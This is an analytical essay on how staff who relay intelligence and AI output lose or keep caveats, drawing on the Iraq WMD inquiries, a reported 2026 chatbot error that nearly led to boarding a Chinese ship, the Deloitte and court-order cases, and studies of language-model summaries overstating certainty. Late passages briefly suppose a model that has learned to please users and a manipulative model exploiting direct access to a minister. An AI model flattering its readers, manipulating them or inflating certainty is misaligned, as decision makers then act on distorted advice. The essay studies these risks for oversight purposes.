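The doubts did get lost further up. In autumn 2002, the head of a CIA division asked an official of the foreign service over lunch whether Americans could meet Curveball. The official called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, but warned that the service would deny this in public. The division head says he told three CIA offices. He thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the case against Iraq had other sources. He didn't know how much of the case depended on Curveball. An analyst who discovered that a model often misdates reports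 would be in the same position if she didn't know which papers had used the model.

An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting on 19 December. One of the chief's staff argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and a CIA weapons analyst argued just as strongly that his reports were reliable. The assistant looked to the weapons analyst for answers. The assistant's summary began by judging Curveball credible, gave five reasons, and mentioned only later that the foreign service might be losing confidence in him. McLaughlin told the Commission that he didn't remember hearing about the meeting.

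The Commission concluded that objections to Curveball "grew less pointed" when officials wrote them down and as the objections moved up the CIA's hierarchy. These officials were professionals who knew the subject, so expertise and written records don't guarantee that doubts will be passed on at full strength.

The division tried other routes. It sent McLaughlin's assistant an email saying that the foreign service couldn't vouch for the information. The division's chief says he struck Curveball's material out of the draft speech. He also says he raised the problem with Tenet by phone the night before Powell spoke, which Tenet denies. McLaughlin remembered asking the weapons analyst about Curveball in early 2003 and getting strong assurances. Extra routes for dissent don't help much if the people who receive a doubt all ask the same expert to settle it.

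The lost doubts probably mattered for Powell's speech. Powell and his staff spent several days removing every claim they thought dubious, so he would probably have cut this one if he had known about the doubts. It's less clear whether they would have changed the decision to go to war. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the Commission as saying it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence".

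Powell's speech also included information from a man whom Defense HUMINT had already declared a fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but hadn't recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning. They began using the report again that July. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check the speech, but didn't realise that the passage came from this man.

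Unlike the dispute over Curveball, this failure could have been avoided without anyone changing their mind. The official only needed to see the source's identity next to the claim. A ministry that uses AI could face a similar problem if it found that one of its models invented dates. Without a record of which papers relied on that model, it could only warn staff and hope they remembered.

### Judgements built on earlier judgements

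Doubts can also disappear when analysts base one uncertain conclusion on another, which the Commission calls "layering". In the 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons agents, much of it added in the past year. The claim about the past year came largely from satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots. Analysts inferred that some of the trucks carried chemical munitions, then inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq had resumed production.

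After the war, imagery analysts judged that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Even the apparent increase in activity may have been due only to there being more photographs. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had grown.

Suppose that an argument has three steps, and each is 80 per cent likely to be right if the one before it is. The chance that all three are right is:

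0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The conclusion might still be true for another reason, but the argument supports it much less than a reader who sees only the last step would think.

Layering also happened across subjects. A senior analyst told the Commission that colleagues working on chemical weapons had been drifting towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme. Curveball's reports, which were about biological weapons, then made them more confident that it did, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The Senate's inquiry also found layering and concluded that it made the errors worse over time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

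A language model could speed this up. If the model in the port example can search the ministry's archive, it may find last year's paper stating that the port is a target and cite it as evidence without mentioning the doubts behind it. If that paper also came from a model, the ministry would treat the AI's earlier guess as support for its new one.

Circular reporting is a similar problem, in which several people pass on one source's information and seem to confirm each other. Intelligence services often share reports without naming the source, so two services that rely on the same informant may each think the other has confirmed the story. The Commission believes this partly explains why so many Western services agreed about Iraq. It could happen inside one agency too, since CIA analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. A minister whose sections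 have all copied one model faces the same false agreement.

People can also agree on a conclusion while rejecting each other's reasons for it. In the 2002 estimate, the CIA and the Energy Department both judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA wouldn't have reached that conclusion without some aluminium tubes that it thought were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which knew more about nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for something else but found Iraq's other activity convincing enough. If each agency was right to reject the other's evidence, nothing supported their shared conclusion. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" hid this disagreement. A minister who hears that three sections agree should therefore ask each one for its reasons.

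### What busy readers saw

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that intelligence officers present to the president each morning. The Commission read a limited number of those about Iraq's weapons and found the same faults as in other papers, in a more extreme form. The articles were so short that they had little room to explain doubts, and the headlines had no room at all. Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. The Commission also thought that a "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic could look like growing evidence even when every article relied on the same source.

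Readers can add to this repetition without realising it. As the WMD Commission explains, senior officials often ask their briefers follow-up questions, and the answers then go out to other readers in the same format. One official's strong interest in a subject can therefore make it look more important to everyone else. If the minister in the port example asks about the port every day, colleagues who receive the answers may think the danger is growing. AI would make answers easier to produce, so the number of papers about a threat could become an even worse guide to how serious it is.

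Officials who ask about the evidence don't always hear the doubts either. In January 2003, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was for an Iraqi nuclear programme apart from the tubes. CIA analysts replied that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. They described the reporting as "fragmentary" but didn't mention that State Department analysts seriously doubted whether the documents behind it were authentic. International inspectors who later received the documents immediately saw that they were forgeries, and one of the documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

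Giving decision makers the full document is not enough to solve the problem. The 2002 estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length. It contained many caveats, including an admission that the agencies knew even less about the state of Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. But that admission appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The Commission thought the estimate's length gave the impression of plenty of evidence and encouraged people to read only the summary at the front, which had fewer caveats. A minister might read a model's complete output in the same way.

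The public saw even fewer caveats. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the secret estimate with an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The white paper's summary left out many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked claims as opinions. It also left out the admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 found that the government's public dossier also didn't make the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

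Politicians then went further than the published papers. President Bush said in October 2002 that the "smoking gun" could come in the form of "a mushroom cloud". *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* contrasts this with the white paper and argues that listeners would infer that Iraq had nuclear weapons or would soon have them. We can't attribute that exaggeration to relays, since a president who had read every caveat could still have chosen the same words.

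The White House refused the Senate committee's request to see the president's daily briefs on Iraq, so the committee couldn't fully determine whether the agencies' judgements had reached policymakers properly. Investigators know much more about how doubts moved inside the CIA than about what the president heard.

### A chatbot's mistake in a standard report

In spring 2026, during a war with Iran, the US military received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it. Schuler (2026) summarises their account in detail in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

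An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

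This is direct evidence about relays, and it supports the laundering view, since the familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence. The analyst may not have intended to deceive anyone. If the chatbot's first answer contained any doubts, rewriting it as a standard report could also have removed them.

The case also supports the view that relays are a safeguard, because people found the error before anyone boarded the ship. But the analyst, who was closest to the AI, didn't stop it. Others stopped it late, when the military was about to take a dangerous step. If the false report had called for no action, they might never have examined it, and it could have stayed on file for later analysts to build on.

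If the commanders had consulted the chatbot directly, they would at least have known that the claim came from it. The British officials in Hughes and colleagues' exercise gave an AI's findings more scrutiny than they usually give other intelligence, and American commanders might have done the same. But a commander with automation bias could have believed the chatbot and ordered the boarding sooner, with no written report for anyone to question.

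The story relies on four unnamed sources, who may have learned some of the details from one another. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but two others might have described the danger differently. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), The Jerusalem Post and Schuler all repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

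The accounts also differ over who misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' summary line says an analyst did, whereas Schuler says a chatbot did. Both descriptions are defensible, since the analyst was responsible for the report. But a military that recorded the case only as an analyst's error would have less reason to reconsider its use of the chatbot, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

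We can't infer from one near miss how often relays stop an AI's errors. The military may catch many false reports before anyone prepares to act, and journalists would rarely hear about those. It may also have acted on other false reports without discovering the errors.

### Which errors a check of the sources can find

Officials resolved the ship case by going back to the underlying intelligence. That wouldn't have worked for Curveball, whose original reports were just as detailed and plausible as the papers that cited them. Curveball himself was unreliable, and the best evidence against him came from other sources, such as the images of the wall.

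Martin divides intelligence into collecting information about the world and processing it in ways that decision makers can't do themselves. Collection failed first with Curveball, because the agencies gathered a liar's story. In the ship case, the chatbot apparently failed at processing, drawing a conclusion that the intelligence didn't support.

An AI advisor can misread its sources or rely on false ones. If the model in the port example misreads a shipping record, an analyst can find the error by opening the record. But if someone has planted false reports for the model to find, she may open every one and see that the model summarised them accurately. To detect the deception, she would need evidence from a separate source or information about who wrote the reports. Requiring staff to check an AI's citations is therefore a good defence against invention and misreading, but a weak one against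 deception by a third party.

Checking an AI's claims also requires telling its sources apart. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly mixed public information with classified intercepts. Readers may have trusted the whole report as much as they would trust intercepts, even if the claim about the cargo came from a less reliable source or from none.

### Sourcing rules and probability words

American intelligence agencies now have written standards that address many of the failures over Iraq. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 covers citations and provides for a short statement about the sources as a whole, where an analyst could write that almost all the information came from one person.

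Before these rules, source descriptions could be nearly useless. The CIA described the former ambassador who looked into the uranium story as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". The Commission reported that the CIA had introduced fuller descriptions in 2004. Agencies that collect intelligence also had to start confirming that their sources were reliable before those sources could be used in a national estimate.

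Directive 203 also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely", for example, means a 55 to 80 per cent chance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The need for fixed meanings was clear long before Iraq. In 1951, the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 per cent. When he learned that an official had taken the phrase to mean much less, he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

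Defining the words has a limited effect if readers keep their own definitions. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which use a similar scale. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the gap. An analyst who writes "likely (55–80 per cent)" should therefore be easier to understand than one who relies on the minister to remember the scale.

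The range also hides differences that could matter. Forecasts of 57 and 78 per cent both become "likely". A minister who closes a consulate whenever the risk is above 60 per cent should act on only one of them, but couldn't tell from the word "likely" which one.

Directive 203 requires analysts to keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement. In the port example, the analyst might write that an attack is likely, then say in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because most of the reports are over a year old. The caveat the section head wants to cut would then be part of the required wording. The 2002 estimate also had confidence ratings, but the Commission found that they were poorly explained and that readers didn't understand them well.

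A standard format can also make a false report more dangerous. Readers who know that reports in this format normally follow strict rules on sources have good reason to trust them more. A chatbot can reproduce the headings, the probability words and the confidence statement without anyone having done the work behind them, and its imitation gains more authority when the genuine reports are more reliable.

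The directives predate chatbots. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, but CNN found that military organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

Citation rules might have helped with the ship if somebody had enforced them for each claim. If the analyst had needed to cite a specific intercept for the nuclear components, searching for one might have exposed the mistake. A general list of the intelligence given to the chatbot would have looked just as thorough but would not have exposed it. The rules would also need to stop analysts from citing the documents a model read as if the analysts had drawn the conclusion themselves. Readers would learn more from a note beside the claim identifying it as a chatbot's inference and naming whoever checked it than from a label on the whole report.

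Departments also need a way to withdraw a claim after it has spread. The Commission found that the agencies couldn't trace which papers and briefings had relied on which sources, so they couldn't reliably correct them all. The CIA had begun work on linking reports electronically to any later warning or recall. The same system could link each paper to the AI system that contributed to it, so that finding a serious error in one paper would prompt a review of the others.

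### What relays dare to pass on

Good rules for expressing doubt don't help if doing so puts an analyst's career at risk. The Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq, and all the analysts it interviewed said that nobody had. It blamed the errors on weak evidence and poor analysis.

Cirincione (2005) argued that the Commission's own report contradicted this. The report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The two findings may be compatible, since an agency's managers can punish dissent without any instruction from politicians. Either way, other analysts would learn that dissent is punished. The Senate committee likewise found that managers had not encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions, according to OnTheIssues, a website that summarises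 political documents.

People can also hold back ideas that nobody has forbidden. Over twelve years, the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. A senior intelligence officer told the Commission that it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. According to CIA analysts, managers there were slow to withdraw Curveball's claims after the war, partly because of how a withdrawal would look to the agency's leaders and the rest of the government.

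Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that open pressure has since become a serious problem. In Curlee's account, US intelligence staff are learning from a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. If that is right, we should be cautious about applying evidence from calmer periods, including experiments in which relays had nothing to lose by speaking up.

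Fear can distort an AI's influence without making the advice that arrives less accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts, half of which the minister would welcome, and is right 80 per cent of the time about both kinds. A frightened analyst passes on all 50 welcome forecasts but only half of the unwelcome ones, chosen at random. The minister receives 75 forecasts, and 80 per cent of them are still right. But two-thirds are now good news, and the analyst has withheld 20 correct warnings.

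In this example, the analyst passes on 75 per cent of right forecasts and 75 per cent of wrong ones. Researchers who measured only those two rates would conclude that she was sending less but not distorting anything. To detect the distortion, they would also have to compare how often she passed on welcome and unwelcome forecasts.

A minister who read the model's output directly would receive the missing warnings, unless the model had also learned to please its users. Leaders who punish unwelcome analysis could replace a model that produced it or have its instructions changed. Changing the instructions might leave no trace outside the department, whereas an analyst can at least resign or complain to a legislature.

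Pressure may also change how analysts use AI. An analyst afraid of delivering bad news could present it as the model's forecast instead of her own. This would be safer for her and make the AI's role clear, but the minister could then dismiss the warning as a machine's mistake. When the news is welcome, she has the opposite incentive and may present the model's work as her own. The minister would then receive the model's reassuring forecasts with an expert's backing and its warnings without it, even if the model was equally accurate about both.

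## Do written summaries by staff and analysts keep what a reader needs to judge them?

Doubts can be lost in a summary even when nobody is afraid to express them. Whoever cuts fifty pages to one has to guess which details the reader can do without, and the reader rarely sees the rest. Researchers have measured these losses most closely in science press offices, whose staff summarise research papers for journalists. This evidence applies by analogy, since people rather than an AI wrote the papers, but a journalist on a deadline depends on the summary much as a minister does.

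### What press officers leave out

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its research paper and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They treated the paper as the baseline, so they measured how far the message changed, not whether it was true.

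The researchers rated claims about causes on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the paper's. They also looked for advice more direct than the paper's, and for conclusions about people that went beyond what a paper on animals or cells had claimed.

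| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after such a release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, these rates imply that about 75 exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release and about 30 followed a faithful one. Journalists added some exaggeration themselves, but roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated stories were based on a release that was already exaggerated.

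A press officer and a journalist might each overstate an exciting study independently, so the figures don't prove that the releases misled anyone. Press officers also aren't solely to blame, because scientists approve their universities' releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. The scientists knew the limits of the research best and had a chance to restore any that the release left out. An analyst who approves her section head's shortened version of her paper has the same chance, and may also miss it.

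The 2014 study found no sign that caution in press releases reduces news coverage, as press officers may fear. Exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to produce news. Releases with a caveat about causes led to at least one story 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those without, but few releases had such caveats and the difference could be due to chance.

### Adding the caveats back

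Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested adding an explicit statement about causation, such as that an observational study can't show that wine causes cancer. Some got both suggestions. In the control group, the researchers only swapped an irrelevant word, such as "beverage" for "drink". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

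When the researchers tried to add a statement to the press release about what the evidence could prove, 15 per cent of news stories included one, compared with 10 per cent otherwise. The difference was not statistically significant. Press offices rejected 45 of the 111 suggested statements, and some control releases already had one, which made any effect harder to detect.

When stories are grouped by what the releases actually said, 20 per cent included such a statement if the release had one, and virtually none did if it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, but the second result is easy to believe, because a journalist who reads only the release has little chance of adding a caveat it lacks. The first result is less encouraging, because it means about four in five stories left out a caveat that was in the release.

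The caveats didn't clearly reduce coverage. Releases assigned to receive a statement led to news coverage 53 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest, so a small reduction remains possible.

Cautious wording in the claim itself also carried over into the news. Headlines matched the evidence 60 per cent of the time when the press release did, and 32 per cent when it didn't. The randomised comparison showed a much smaller but significant difference, 56 against 52 per cent. The analyst in the port example might therefore do better to write "mostly old reports suggest an attack" than to put the age of the reports in a separate sentence, which the briefer can drop without changing the claim.

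Measuring what summaries lose may reduce the losses. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer causal overstatements in press releases after a 2014 academic study of health news. The timing doesn't prove that the study caused the fall, but a ministry could easily try comparing a few of its own summaries with the originals and showing staff the results.

### What a model drops before anyone reads its summary

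When staff ask a model for a summary, the text they read may already lack some of the original's caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as general if it left out the numbers or groups that limited it, presented a past result as a present-tense fact, or recommended an action.

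In one case, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". A doctor who read only that would not know how long the trial lasted, or that the original conclusion contained no general claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one far more often, and asking for accuracy usually made this worse:

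| Model | General conclusions after a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The Claude models were the exception, with no significant increase over the abstracts. Some of the changes that counted as more general were slight, such as turning "was associated" into "is associated", so the figures probably overstate how often a summary would lead someone to a worse decision.

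Human specialists generalised less than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee also used 100 full articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together as for the experts. But these experts were writing for other experts. The British press officers exaggerated in a third or more of their releases, which is within the range of the models' results, although the two studies scored different things.

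All of these models are now old, but *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a reason to expect the problem in a later one, ChatGPT-5. It suggests that models may overuse general claims because they rate them as more credible than they should, though it tested only how models judged such claims and not how they summarised. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested rewriting, and found that up to 75 per cent of outputs changed how certain the text sounded. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. With medical text, the tendency to raise it had grown by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase.

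Its example comes from Qwen3 8B, a small model that turned a radiologist's tentative reading into a firm diagnosis. This example doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 do the same.

The two studies also had conflicting results for a possible remedy, the least random setting, which makes a model choose the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76 per cent, but in *From 'May' to 'Is'* the equivalent setting consistently increased distortion. A ministry would therefore have to test the setting with its own model and its own papers.

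Other comparisons favour the models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* scored ten AI summaries of prostate cancer research at 88.9 per cent for faithfulness, against 61.6 per cent for plain-language summaries by people. But the human summaries came from a different dataset, so they may have been harder to write.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* offers a fairer comparison. At a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, each pair about the same patient, without knowing which summary a physician had written. They rated the AI's summaries about as correct as the physicians', more concise, and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5 per cent of the physicians' summaries and 85.3 per cent of the AI's. Completeness matters most for caveats, because a summary can be entirely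 correct and still omit the reason to doubt it.

### Finding out who dropped a caveat

A reviewer has to compare the source material, the AI's output and the finished paper to tell what the model left out from what the analyst left out. Suppose the reports about the port contain 100 important caveats. The model's two-page summary keeps 70 of them, and the analyst's paper keeps 42. The analyst dropped 28, but the model had already dropped the other 30, so a minister reading the AI's output directly would have missed those too.

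A reviewer who compared only the reports with the finished paper would find 58 caveats missing, but couldn't tell whether the ministry needed a better model or a more careful analyst. Comparing the paper only with the AI's output would reveal fewer than half of these omissions, because the AI had already made the rest.

An analyst can also restore caveats if she opens the reports, but she has little reason to open them when the summary reads well. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment rarely changed an AI's paragraph, even though it was about their own opinions.

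### Deloitte's invented sources

A summary can also mislead by citing support that doesn't exist. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two works that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article under the wrong title, and its summary of a court case contained errors. This is direct evidence about relays, because staff passed an AI's output to a client under the firm's name.

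Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, after a journalist contacted them, officials at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte asking for an urgent explanation. The department later released the letters. Deloitte should have found the errors before delivering the report, and its chief executive accepted in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The department also missed the errors before publishing the report.

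The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations. In September, Deloitte told the finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected that Deloitte had never told her department this. Deloitte acknowledged it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

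The revised report disclosed its use of AI selectively. Deloitte's letter about the changes says the methodology sections now record the agreed use of AI on the technical work. It doesn't mention any note about the AI that handled the citations, which readers needed to know about to judge the sources.

Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. If the recommendations could stand without those citations, the citations had made them look better supported than they were. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

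### Court orders drafted with AI

Two American federal judges issued faulty decisions in the summer of 2025 after their staff used AI. A judge's clerks and interns are relays, since they research the law and draft text that the judge then issues as a ruling.

In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research in a case about the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge listing the errors in his 30 June opinion. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they denied making, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that didn't contain them, and misreported the outcomes of some cases.

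In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft an order for Judge Henry Wingate. According to Grassley's other letter (2025), the 20 July order named people and organisations that weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law at issue, and relied on statements by four people who didn't appear in the record.

Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) gave similar explanations in October. Each said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake before that review. Neither said whether he had read the draft himself. In both cases, the defendants' lawyers reported the errors on 22 July, and the judges withdrew or replaced their decisions the next day. The New Jersey opinion had stood for more than three weeks.

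The judges disclosed little at first. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" in August and declined to explain further. In a footnote to his new opinion, Neals said the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention ChatGPT. Both confirmed the use of AI only after Grassley wrote to them.

Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told staff only verbally, and the intern used it without telling anyone. A ban gives little protection if the reviewer who would notice a violation never sees the draft. In its interim guidance, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) instead tells staff to verify all AI output and to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but people who admit using it are trusted less, which gives staff a reason not to disclose it.

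In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. Rudge knew the research, and the lawyers knew what their clients had said and had a strong interest in finding mistakes. A confidential paper about the port has no such readers. These cases may also give a misleading picture of which errors are most common, because a nonexistent book is easier for anyone to detect than a missing caveat, which a reader can notice only with the original material.

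### When less information led to better decisions

Leaving out information can help readers. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real loan applications. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time and paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI model trained on earlier loans estimated each applicant's chance of repaying.

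Every specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI's score from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw the application and were told the threshold (30, 50 or 70) and whether the score was above or below it, but not the score itself.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
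|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67% |

Telling readers only whether the score was above 50 worked better than giving them the full score, by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. An ideal reader could not have gained from the change, because the message contained strictly less information, but real readers can gain if they misjudge the full score. Suppose a specialist approves loans only when the score is above 65, although applicants above 50 are more likely than not to repay. With the full score, the specialist wrongly rejects an applicant at 55. Told only that the score is above 50, the specialist can't distinguish that applicant from one at 80, and may approve both.

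The simpler message therefore worked by increasing the AI's influence, which was good in this setting because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. They would have been right 82 per cent of the time if they had always followed the AI. A minister often does have useful information that the model lacks. Suppose the minister has learned something that halves the odds of an attack. A forecast of 55 per cent should then fall to about 38 per cent, but one of 95 per cent should fall only to about 90. If the briefing paper says only "above 50 per cent", the minister can't tell how likely an attack still is.

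The thresholds of 30 and 70 did no better than leaving the AI out, so simplifying isn't enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong chose 50 because a wrong approval and a wrong denial were equally bad for the specialists. If a missed attack would do four times as much harm as closing the consulate unnecessarily, the minister should close it whenever the risk exceeds 20 per cent, the point at which the expected harms of staying open and closing are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A section head who reported only whether the risk was above 50 per cent would be using the wrong threshold.

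The researchers also fixed their rule in advance, derived it from the decision at hand, and told the specialists how the AI performed. A section head who shortens a paper does none of this. He chooses what to cut case by case, often with his own view about the port, and the minister doesn't know what he removed. The loan score already reflected what the model knew about each applicant, but the model's 65 per cent may not fully account for the age of the old reports. If it doesn't, the minister needs the note about their age to know how far to trust the number. Cutting that note may then do a lot of harm, even if rounding 65 per cent to "likely" does little.

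### Attaching the original

An analyst could avoid choosing between a short paper and a complete one by attaching the AI's original output. The attachment can restore only the caveats she removed, not those the model had already removed. In the earlier example, it holds 28 caveats that her paper lacks. If the minister opens one attachment in five, the minister sees an average of about six of them, which brings the total to 48 out of 100.

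An estimate that one in five ministers would open an attachment may not be too pessimistic. Participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's study viewed the personal AI's advice about a fifth of the time when they had to type a long code to see it. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, over half of the loan specialists preferred a simple above-or-below message, or no AI at all, to the full score. Neither study tested ministers with attachments, and a minister about to close a consulate has more at stake than either group did.

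Attaching the sources may help more than attaching the AI's output. Wingate's staff now have to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, so this rule can expose an invented source even if the judge never reads the attachments. It would have caught Crawford's nonexistent books. It wouldn't catch the false quotations in the New Jersey opinion, which were attributed to real decisions, unless somebody read those decisions.

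Attaching the AI's original text can also do harm. If the model is manipulative, the attachment gives it the direct access to the minister that the analyst was supposed to prevent. Staff may also check less carefully if they can say afterwards that the minister had everything. The ministry could avoid some of this harm by keeping the original on file, with a link for anyone who wants it, and having a reviewer read a random sample.

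The reviewer could make careless cutting risky without reading much. If she opens one original in ten at random and always notices a missing caveat, an analyst who drops an important caveat from each of ten papers has a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once.
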